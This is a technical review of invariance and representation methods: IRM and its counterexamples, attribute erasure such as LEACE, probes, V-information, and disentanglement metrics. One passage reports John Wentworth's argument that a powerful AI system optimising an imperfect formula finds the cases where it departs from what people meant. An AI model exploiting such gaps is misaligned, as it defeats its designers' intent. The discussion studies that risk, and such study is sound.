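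The relaxed condition holds in both environments, but the original definition does not. When the bits disagree, the predictor outputs 0.2943, while the average label is 0.10/0.26 ≈ 0.38 in one environment and 0.15/0.30 = 0.50 in the other. When they agree, it outputs 0.9557, while the averages are about 0.95 and 0.93. So the predictor is too cautious when the bits disagree and too confident when they agree. These errors cancel in the relaxed condition, which only requires that rescaling all the outputs together would not help.

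For α = 0.1, the cancellation holds for every β. The relaxed predictor is 0.625·X₁ + 0.331·X₂, and both sides of the condition equal 0.5 + 0.331(1 − 2β). The penalty is therefore zero even in the test environment, where the predictor does badly. Adding training environments doesn't help as long as β stays below 0.28 in all of them, because this predictor then has a lower training loss than the invariant one. Increasing λ doesn't help either, because it moves the solution from the ordinary predictor to the relaxed one, which relies more on colour.

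Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, calculated that these extra solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. This explains why the relaxation succeeded at α = 0.25. Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure with the logistic loss in the training environments (0.05, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.2).

The failure affects confidence rather than decisions. In the second case, all three predictors take their sign from the shape, so each is right 90% of the time even after colour reverses, and comparing their accuracies would show no difference.

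Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the fault to the restriction on the head. Under the full definition with squared error, the average label at output z has to equal z in each environment, so it is the same in all of them. The restricted version only requires E[fY] to equal E[f²] within each environment. Since E[f²] is 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other, both can meet this condition without matching each other.

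### Predictors that meet the definition and still generalise badly

A better approximation would fix the two-bit example, but other failures come from the definition itself. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family of environments with two features, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. In every environment the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone, so the predictors 0.3·X₁ and 0.3·X₂ are both truly invariant. The environments differ in how often X₂ is 0, which depends on a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3. The loss of 0.3·X₁ is always 0.47, and the loss of 0.3·X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ.

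If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM yields the predictor 0.3·X₂. At θ = −0.1, this predictor's loss is 0.461. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ becomes 0 almost always and the loss rises to 0.5, no better than always answering 0. Requiring the joint distribution of predictions and labels to be the same in every environment would rule out this predictor, but no predictor can meet that requirement if the labels are more balanced in some environments than in others, so Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict.

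A predictor can also be invariant across the training environments but not beyond them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others have a mean that depends on the environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the encoder is linear, IRM recovers the right predictor only when there are more environments than unstable features, so fifty unstable background features would require at least 51 environments. With fewer, some combination of unstable features has the same relation to the label in every training environment, and a predictor that uses it has a lower training loss than the right one. In the two-bit example, by contrast, two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictor under the full definition, but the relaxed condition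 fails with any number of environments.

For nonlinear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalty but fails on distant data. It defines a region around the typical unstable features of each training environment. It uses only the stable features for inputs inside these regions and all features for inputs outside them. Almost all the training data falls inside, so the penalty is tiny. Data from a sufficiently different environment falls almost entirely outside, where the predictor behaves as it would without IRM. If the unstable correlations reverse there, it can be wrong on more than 95% of inputs.

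This construction proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the encoder memorise them. Their two-bit counterexample doesn't need environments like these, since all four combinations of bits occur in every environment.

### Small samples

A finite sample causes trouble even with the right definition and enough environments. In the environments (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), shape is exactly equally reliable, and both IRM and its relaxed version find the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues then imitated sampling noise by changing the numbers slightly, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). When the shape bit is +1, the average label is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so shape no longer meets the exact condition. The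 relaxed version, applied strictly, then always outputs 0.

The soft penalty tolerates some noise. As λ increased, IRMv1 gave similar results on the exact and noisy environments until it abruptly switched to predicting 0 on the noisy ones. So λ must be large enough to have an effect but small enough for the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

### What happened with trained networks

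Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label is whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Predicting the label from colour gives the wrong answer for 10% and 20% of images in the two training environments, which is better than predicting it from the digit, but for 90% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 75% that a model would get by recognising every digit correctly.

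According to Kamath and colleagues, however, the IRMv1 result came from using the test environment to help choose the training settings. They trained networks with random settings instead. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training on the original problem, but the two methods did about equally well on a version built from Kamath and colleagues' two-bit counterexample. The predicted failure therefore appeared in a milder form, and it was more visible in networks that processed shape and colour separately.

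The choice of settings mattered just as much in a larger comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, introduced the DomainBed testbed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Its first version compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding out one environment for testing, and used three different rules for choosing the settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%.

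With this rule, IRM got 51.8% accuracy on Colored MNIST and ordinary training got 52.0%, averaged over the choice of test environment. When they chose settings on images from the test environment, IRM got 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The penalty can therefore produce a network that relies less on colour, but accuracy in the training environments is a poor way to find that network, because colour helps predict the label there.

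DomainBed is strong evidence that IRM brought little practical benefit on the usual benchmarks, but weaker evidence about whether IRM captures invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environments change how the images look (photographs or cartoons, for instance) but probably not how the images relate to labels.

### Repairs, and where they fail

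Huh and Baidya compare environments directly by requiring E_e[fY] to be the same in all of them. In the two-bit problem, this expectation is a weighted sum of the two bits' reliabilities. Only colour's reliability varies between environments, so the condition holds only if colour has zero weight. The relaxed predictor fails the condition because its expectation is 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in another. For linear problems, they proved that the condition removes every unstable feature if there are more environments than unstable features and the environments are varied enough.

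Huh and Baidya's formula avoids a false positive, but the proof assumes that labels have the same distribution in every environment. Without this assumption, the condition can reject the right predictor. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example with X₁ and X₂, the right prediction is X₁, but E[X₁Y] is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the condition rejects it.

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, return to the original two-level problem and drop the linear restriction. They adjust a copy of the network to one environment by gradient descent, measure the copy's loss in the other environments, and update the original network to reduce that loss. They also penalise the spread of these losses. They report better results than IRMv1, including with little data. But a few gradient steps only approximate the search for the best head, so this method also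 optimises a substitute for the definition.

Another group of methods penalises differences in risk between environments. The widely used V-REx adds the variance of the environments' risks to their average. This works in the two-bit problem, where IRM's predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments and the relaxed one has losses of 0.15 and 0.17. However, equal risk is a different property from a stable relation to the label. Suppose that 10% of clear pictures and 30% of blurry ones have wrong labels. A predictor that identifies the animal perfectly from its shape alone will disagree with 14% of the labels in an environment where a fifth of the pictures are blurry, and with 26% where four fifths are. V-REx penalises this predictor even though it relies on no unstable feature.

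Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, using a variant of Colored MNIST in which label noise depends on the digit. When every environment had the same mix of digits, the V-REx penalty was 0 for a predictor that used only the digit and 0.0054 for one that used only colour. When the mix differed between environments, the penalty was 0.0011 for the digit predictor and 0.0004 for the colour predictor, so it favoured the wrong one.

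Their repair is to weight the examples before comparing risks, so that each environment counts the stable features in the same proportions. The digit predictor's penalty was then 0 in both versions. With different digit mixes, networks trained this way reached 74.7% accuracy, against 61.3% for IRM, 58.2% for V-REx and 51.1% for ordinary training. (Wong and colleagues chose the settings on data from the test environment.)

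The weights depend on the distribution of the stable features, but finding those features is the problem to be solved. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the weights and training the predictor, a process that is not guaranteed to converge. If the weights are all zero, every predictor passes, so the objective includes another term that encourages the environments to overlap.

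On five of the DomainBed datasets, Wong and colleagues' method averaged 62.5% accuracy, ordinary training 62.0%, V-REx 61.0% and IRM 60.1%. Even with settings chosen on the test environment, the newest of these penalties beat ordinary training, which uses no penalty, by only half a point. All four methods started from features that ordinary training had already learned, which may have narrowed the differences.

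## Removing information about an attribute: failed predictors, zero covariance and zero mutual information

A company that ranks job applicants from short biographies may want the representation of each biography to reveal nothing about the applicant's gender. Deleting the word "she" is not enough, because hobbies, names and professions also predict gender, so researchers try to remove the attribute from the codes themselves. They have used four conditions to define success, listed here roughly from weak to strong:

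- One particular predictor, trained to recover the attribute from the codes, does no better than guessing.
- No linear predictor does better than a constant one.
- No predictor in some larger chosen class does better than a constant one.
- The codes and the attribute have zero mutual information, so no predictor of any kind does better.

A small example shows how far apart these conditions can be. Suppose that the representation is a single code X, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and that the attribute is Y = X². The covariance is

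E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0

and the best straight line for predicting Y from X is flat, at 2/3. But a predictor that can square its input is always right. Since X determines Y, their mutual information is the whole uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) = ⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.918 bits

The code meets the linear condition, yet it reveals the attribute completely.

### One predictor fails

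A common way to remove an attribute is to train the encoder against a predictor called the *adversary*. The adversary learns to recover the attribute from the codes, while the encoder learns to do its main task and to make the adversary fail. The codes may still contain the attribute even after the adversary's accuracy has fallen to chance.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this conclusion on Twitter messages. They trained encoders to predict whether a message was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the writer's race (inferred mainly from dialect and location), gender and age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. They then froze the trained encoder and trained a new predictor, the *attacker*, with the same architecture as the adversary and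 on the same messages.

On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy for race was 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0%. On the mention task, the attacker reached 63.1% for race, 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age. Adversarial training did reduce the leak, since without it the attacker's accuracy for race was 64.5% on the sentiment task and 71.5% on the mention task. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once reduced it further, but none eliminated it. The attacker probably does better than the adversary because the encoder keeps changing in response to the adversary. An accuracy of 49.0% may mean only that the adversary has not yet adapted to the latest encoder, whereas the attacker is trained on a fixed one.

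Work on word vectors used an even narrower condition. These vectors represent words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Two well-known methods for removing gender bias measured the bias of a word w as

w · (he − she)

where each word stands for its vector. One method sets this quantity to zero for words such as "nurse" that are neutral by definition. The other trains new vectors with most of the gender information in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

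Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and clustered their debiased vectors without using gender labels. The two clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with the first debiasing method and 85.6% with the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words recovered the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The projection was a good measure of bias in ordinary word vectors, but setting it to zero left most of the similarities between words intact.

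### No linear predictor succeeds

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, block every linear predictor at once. They prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant.
- The average code vector is the same for every value of the attribute.
- Every code has zero covariance with the attribute.

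The second condition implies the first. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average code vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. If all the groups share one average vector, the average output is the same for every group, so always predicting that value does at least as well as the linear predictor.

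LEACE itself is a formula that edits the codes to meet these conditions:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The matrix W *whitens* the codes, making their coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. P picks out the directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For an attribute with two values, the formula removes a single direction. The formula makes the smallest change to the codes, in mean squared distance, of any linear edit that meets the conditions.

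Belrose and colleagues applied the formula to biographies represented by BERT, a language model. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly predicted women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

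One possible explanation is that the condition compares men and women overall. A code might be higher for women than for men among nurses but lower for women among surgeons, so the overall averages can be equal even though the code reveals gender within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore separates global erasure from erasure within each class of the task. If most nurses are women, a representation with no information about gender cannot record exactly who is a nurse. Someone who wants to keep information about profession would instead require that the codes reveal nothing about gender beyond what the profession reveals.

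The linear condition also doesn't rule out accurate linear prediction, because it concerns convex losses and not accuracy. Suppose that a code is always 0 for men, and for women is −2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the code zero weight. But the rule "female if the code is above 0.5" is right for all the men and two thirds of the women, or 83% of people if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can also rank one group above the other more often than chance when the group averages are equal.

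A further problem is that a network's later layers are not linear. In the X² example, two standard units can recover the attribute, because max(0, X) + max(0, −X) equals X² when X is −1, 0 or 1. Belrose and colleagues therefore also propose applying the formula before every layer in turn, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They leave open whether a network trained under this constraint would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

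### No predictor in a chosen class succeeds

The linear condition is one case of a more general idea. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the class V of predictors that an observer can use. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest expected value of −log(probability assigned to Y) that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The *V-information* is

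I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. In the X² example, V-information is 0 for logistic regression on X and 0.918 bits for logistic regression on X and X² together.

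Computation can increase V-information but not mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, but an ordinary language-processing program can predict the subject only from the plain text. Similarly, a layer that turns X into X² adds no mutual information about the attribute, but raises the information available to a linear predictor from 0 to 0.918 bits. Zero V-information therefore guarantees that a network cannot use an attribute only if V includes everything the network's later layers can compute.

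A limited class V has the advantage that researchers can check it. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from N samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if V is not too complex. But protection against one class may not extend to another. Belrose and colleagues note that nonlinear erasers built for one kernel (a family of curved predictors) did not generalise well to other kernels. They conjecture that nobody can protect an attribute from a general nonlinear adversary without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

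### When a predictor succeeds for the wrong reason

Researchers also use predictors, called probes, to learn what a network represents, but a probe's success can mislead them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. To see how much a probe could learn by itself, they gave each distinct word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

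A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

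*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the representation identifies the word. A probe that works by prompting the language model appeared to be the least selective when measured with control tasks, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

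Whether low selectivity matters depends on the purpose. If the aim is to hide an attribute, a probe that predicts it on new data shows that the codes still contain information about it, even if the probe memorised words. But if the question is whether the network organises its codes by part of speech, the same result is only weak evidence that it does.

A probe's success is even weaker evidence that the network uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on equally many ordinary examples. Much of the information seems to come from the pretrained word vectors.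 In a separate comparison, starting the same type of network from random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

A more direct test is to erase the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* and found that high probe accuracy does not imply that a model uses the property. But the result of such a test depends on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. With an older erasure method, the loss rose to 3.24. Both methods remove the linear information about part of speech, so much of the larger rise probably comes from damage to other features.

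### What lies inside and outside a concept's subspace

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure such damage separately. A *concept subspace* is a set of directions that supposedly represents a concept such as gender. They train linear probes on the part of the representation inside the subspace and on the part outside it, and compute four scores:

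- *Retention* is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
- *Leakage* is the accuracy for the concept outside it.
- *Purity* is the error rate for a different concept inside the subspace, so higher is better.
- *Interference* is the error rate for that other concept outside the subspace, so lower is better.

Retention and leakage together show whether the subspace *contains* the concept. Naowarat and colleagues applied the scores to BERT's representations of biographies, with gender and profession as the two concepts. They computed one subspace from the weights of a logistic regression and another with LEACE. All figures are percentages, and "ideal" is their benchmark for the best case.

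| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Both gender subspaces predict gender almost perfectly, so a researcher who measured only retention could take either for "the" gender subspace. But after the subspace found by logistic regression is removed, a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy. LEACE leaves much less gender information. However, using LEACE to remove profession raises the error rate for gender from about 1% to 15%, while using it to remove gender barely affects predictions of profession.

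Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to fit the subspace, train the probes and test them. This matters because LEACE equalises the group averages of the sample it is fitted on, and the averages of a new sample will differ slightly. They used LEACE to remove speaker identity from HuBERT, a speech model. When the fitting data came from different speakers, probes still identified the speaker 54.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% before removal and 2.7% by chance. When they fitted the subspace on the probe's own training data, the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

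Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this kind of perfect score can follow from algebra alone. If researchers fit an eraser that equalises group averages and train a logistic probe on the same sample, the probe must learn to ignore the codes, even if the erasure fails on new data.

Jin and colleagues mainly study another measurement based on erasure. A researcher trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses, trains another, and continues until a probe fails. Some studies take the number of rounds as the number of dimensions the network uses for the concept. Jin and colleagues prove that this number can change when the codes are rewritten without losing any information.

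Let S and N be independent draws from the same bell curve, and let the label be the sign of S. If the codes are (S, N), the first probe uses S, removing it leaves only N, and the count is one. If the codes are instead (S+N, N), no information is lost, because subtracting the second code from the first gives S. The first probe uses this difference. But removing the difference by a perpendicular projection leaves the sum of the two codes, S+2N, which still has a correlation of about 0.45 with S. A second probe can use this sum, so the count is two, and removing the sum destroys N as well. A single better-chosen edit is enough. LEACE, for instance, accounts for the correlation between the codes and turns (S+N, N) into (N, N).

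The discrepancy can be much larger. Jin and colleagues tested a representation with eight codes and a concept that needs two dimensions. The count was two in ordinary coordinates but eight in all 200 of the stretched coordinate systems they tried. When they measured angles by the covariance of the codes, the count was two every time. They also copied a procedure from a study of video models, using 4,000 samples and a representation with four codes. In the rewritten coordinates, the average count was 5.75, more than the number of codes. The count therefore depends on the procedure and the coordinates, although the erasure can still be useful.

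### Mutual information as a "True Name"

The strongest condition, zero mutual information, does not depend on coordinates or on the choice of predictor. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses it in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) to argue that some formulas capture a concept well enough to withstand strong optimisation. In his example, engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but an adversary recovers the secrets from more complicated statistics. If the mutual information had been zero, no amount of effort would have recovered anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

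Wentworth calls such a formula a *True Name*, and argues that alignment needs True Names for concepts such as goals and optimisation, because a powerful AI system that optimises an imperfect formula will find the cases where the formula departs from what people meant. Wentworth proposes testing a True Name by showing, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

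Mutual information passes the mathematical part of this test for a single observed signal. Every predictor fails if it is zero and nearly fails if it is small. For example, if an attribute has two equally common values, 0.01 bits of mutual information limits any predictor's accuracy to about 56%. Covariance gives no such limit, as the X² example shows.

A commenter on the post objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is zero. If two independent fair coins are tossed three times each, both may come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from these tosses is 0.918 bits, although the true value is zero. The commenter added that the true value for two physical signals is never exactly zero, because some influence always connects them.

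Wentworth replied that imperfect formulas cause trouble because they generalise badly, not because they are approximate. If a formula is within ε of the true value for every option, the option it ranks highest can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the formula can overrate its top choice by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Serious failures require a formula that is accurate in familiar cases but far off in others. By this argument, a tiny leak is harmless and does not have to be reduced to exactly zero.

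The commenter answered that finite samples cannot establish even approximate values. This is correct unless one assumes something about the signals. Suppose every biography gets a different code. The mutual information is 0 if the attribute is a coin toss unrelated to the code, and 1 bit if it is a fixed but patternless function of the code. Samples from the two cases look the same, however many there are, because no code ever repeats. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on guaranteed lower bounds for mutual information. But certifying that an attribute is absent requires an upper bound, and samples cannot provide a useful one in this example.

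Wentworth responded that engineers can often design for a property they could not detect in general. For instance, programmers write programs that avoid infinite loops, although no procedure can identify every program that has one. Belrose and colleagues similarly suggest that if a known algorithm generates the data, one can erase an attribute by cutting the causal links between it and the codes. This works for a shielded device or a simulated dataset, but it doesn't help much with real biographies, where the attribute may affect almost any sentence in ways nobody has written down.

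So Wentworth is right that a formula can express "reveals nothing" without the gaps that covariance has, and that small errors in it do little harm, but the commenter is also right that the formula does not provide a test for a trained encoder. To test one, researchers have to rely on a limited class of predictors and accept that a predictor outside the class might still predict the attribute.

Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee covers only the signals included in the calculation. A device's radio signal and its electricity use might reveal a secret key only in combination, like the earlier XOR code and its companion, so the engineers would have to consider jointly everything the adversary can observe.

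## Disentanglement: five metrics and the representations they misjudge

Unlike erasure, disentangling is meant to keep every factor and separate each from the others. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of disentanglement, but most metrics start from this intuition.

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, point out that it has two readings, and that different metrics serve different ones:

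- *Modularity*: each code reflects only one factor.
- *Compactness*: each factor sits in only one code.

An encoder with exactly one code for each factor has both properties. If several codes share one factor, the encoder can be modular but not compact. If one code holds several factors, it can be compact but not modular. (Some researchers have sought a definition in group theory or logic instead, which is the subject of the next section.)

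### How the metrics work

The factors are z1 to zK and the codes are c1 to cN. All five metrics require the true value of every factor, so researchers mostly compute them on synthetic images.

BetaVAE, which shares its name with the β-VAE model, tests whether a classifier can tell which factor stayed the same within pairs of images:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as colour.
2. Generate a batch of image pairs. The two images in a pair have the same colour, and all other factors vary freely.
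3. Encode the images, take the absolute difference between the two images in each code, and average over the batch.
4. Repeat this many times, and train a linear classifier to name the chosen factor from the averaged differences.

The score is the classifier's accuracy. If colour has a code of its own, the difference in that code is zero whenever colour is the chosen factor, so the classifier can easily identify it.

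FactorVAE uses a simpler classifier. All images in a batch have the same value of one factor. The program divides every code by its standard deviation over the whole dataset and finds the code that varies least within the batch. It then guesses the factor that most often goes with that code. The score is again the accuracy. BetaVAE and FactorVAE are both meant to measure modularity, and random guessing scores 1/K on both.

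DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three separate scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. They train one predictor per factor on all the codes and record R_ij, the importance of code i for predicting factor j. The predictor can be a lasso (a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero) or a set of decision trees. Each code's importances then become shares that add up to 1:

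p_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik

D_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log_K p_ij

D_i is 1 if the code matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The disentanglement score is a weighted average over codes,

D = Σ_i ρ_i D_i

where ρ_i is code i's share of the total importance. D measures modularity. Completeness applies the same entropy formula to each factor's importances across the codes, so it measures compactness. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors. Papers that report only "DCI" usually mean D, and so does the rest of this section.

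SAP, short for separated attribute predictability, fits a separate linear regression from each single code to each factor. S_ij is the R² of the regression from code i to factor j. For each factor, SAP takes the gap between the best code and the runner-up, then averages the gaps:

SAP = (1/K) Σ_j (S_best,j − S_second,j)

The mutual information gap, MIG, replaces R² with mutual information and divides by the factor's entropy H:

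MIG = (1/K) Σ_j [ I(c_best; z_j) − I(c_second; z_j) ] / H(z_j)

Watters and colleagues measured this gap on their position codes. SAP and MIG both measure compactness, because the gap closes when a second code also predicts the factor.

### Two encoders with opposite scores

Let the factors be two independent digits, z1 and z2, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A *packed* encoder outputs (z1 + 10·z2, 0). Its first code is a number from 0 to 99 that determines both digits, and its second code is always 0. The first code's mutual information with each digit equals the digit's entropy, log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and the second code's is zero. The gap divided by the entropy is (3.32 − 0)/3.32 = 1 for both digits, so MIG is 1.

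For DCI, both predictors have to rely entirely on the packed code, so each digit accounts for half of its importance:

D₁ = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0

The unused code has no weight, and DCI is 0.

A *duplicating* encoder outputs (z1, z1, z2, z2). Two codes are equally informative about each digit, so MIG is 0. But each code reflects only one digit, so DCI is 1.

The table gives the scores for these encoders, for the plain encoder (z1, z2), and for one that adds the last digit of z1 + z2 as a third code. The scores are exact, computed with decision trees for DCI and linear regression for SAP.

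| Metric | Meant to measure | Plain | Packed | Duplicating | Plain + last digit of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Modularity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE | Modularity | 1 | 0.5 (chance) | 1 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | Modularity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | Compactness | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SAP | Compactness | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| MIG | Compactness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

BetaVAE gives the packed encoder a perfect score because the classifier can tell which factor a pair shares from the size of the difference alone. Pairs with the same z2 differ by about 3.3 on average in the packed code, and pairs with the same z1 differ by about 33. SAP is 0.5 because the packed code explains 99% of the variance in z2 but only 1% of the variance in z1.

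All five metrics get the last encoder wrong. Changing either digit always changes the third code, so this code reflects two factors and each factor affects two codes. But for any given value of z1, all ten values of the third code are equally likely, and the same holds for z2. The third code alone therefore gives no information about either digit, just as the XOR code gave none about the lamp. SAP and MIG evaluate one code at a time. DCI's predictors take all the codes as input, but the third doesn't improve their predictions because another code already gives the answer.

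The metrics disagree about the packed and duplicating encoders because they measure different properties. Most people would prefer modularity here, since the packed encoder hardly separates anything and the duplicating encoder is only redundant. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) use angles to argue for modularity. An encoder that stores an angle as one number gives 359° and 1° very different codes, although the two directions are almost the same. Storing the cosine and the sine avoids the jump but takes two codes. When they encoded four angles this way, DCI with decision trees was 1.0 and MIG was 0.0. Compactness is still a reasonable aim for someone who wants a single control for each factor, for example to edit images.

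Carbonneau and colleagues also tested duplicated codes. MIG and SAP were 0 whether the code held two copies of each factor or four, so neither metric measures how far an encoder is from being compact. Completeness computed with decision trees fell from 0.7 with two copies to 0.4 with four. Completeness computed with a lasso was 1.0 in both cases, because the lasso keeps one copy and sets the weights of the others to zero.

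### Counterexamples within one reading

Choosing a property first does not make its metrics reliable. Sepliarskaia and colleagues asked whether each metric gives a high score to every representation that has the property it is meant to measure, and a low score to every representation that lacks it. By their analysis, BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI and SAP each fail both tests.

**BetaVAE and FactorVAE** can both give low scores to modular encoders that omit some factors. Suppose an encoder has one clean code for each of three factors and ignores the other seven. FactorVAE can identify the fixed factor only when it is one of the three, so the score is 0.3, even though no code mixes factors.

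Both can also give high scores to representations whose codes mix factors. In one of Sepliarskaia and colleagues' examples, the first code copies either z1 or z2 at random, the second copies z2 or z3, and the third copies z1 or z3. Fixing a factor makes the two codes that can copy it vary less, and this pair is different for each factor. The linear classifier can therefore identify the fixed factor from its pair, and the BetaVAE score is 0.9967. Carbonneau and colleagues found the same problem with eight factors arranged in a ring, where BetaVAE gave a perfect score even though each code was an equal mixture of two neighbouring factors.

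The example for FactorVAE uses three independent, normally distributed factors and these codes:

c1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.4·z2 + 0.5·z3

c2 = 0.4·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 0.5·z3

c3 = 0.4·z1 + 0.4·z2 + 0.6·z3

When z1 is constant, c1 keeps 62% of its variance and c2 and c3 each keep about 76%, so c1 varies least. Likewise, c2 varies least when z2 is constant, and c3 when z3 is constant. The FactorVAE score is therefore 1, although every code is a nearly even blend of all three factors. The score depends only on which code varies least, so a small difference counts as much as a large one.

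The weakness of **SAP** is its linear regression. If two factors are uniform between −1 and 1 and the codes are z1¹⁵ and z2¹⁵, each code determines its factor exactly, so the encoder is both modular and compact. But a linear fit between each factor and its code has an R² of only 0.32, so SAP is 0.32.

SAP can also give a high score to an encoder that isn't compact. Sepliarskaia and colleagues take the codes (z1, z1²⁵ + z2²⁵, z2), where each factor affects two codes, and they report a SAP of 0.98. Calculating R² exactly gives a SAP of about 0.90, which is still high.

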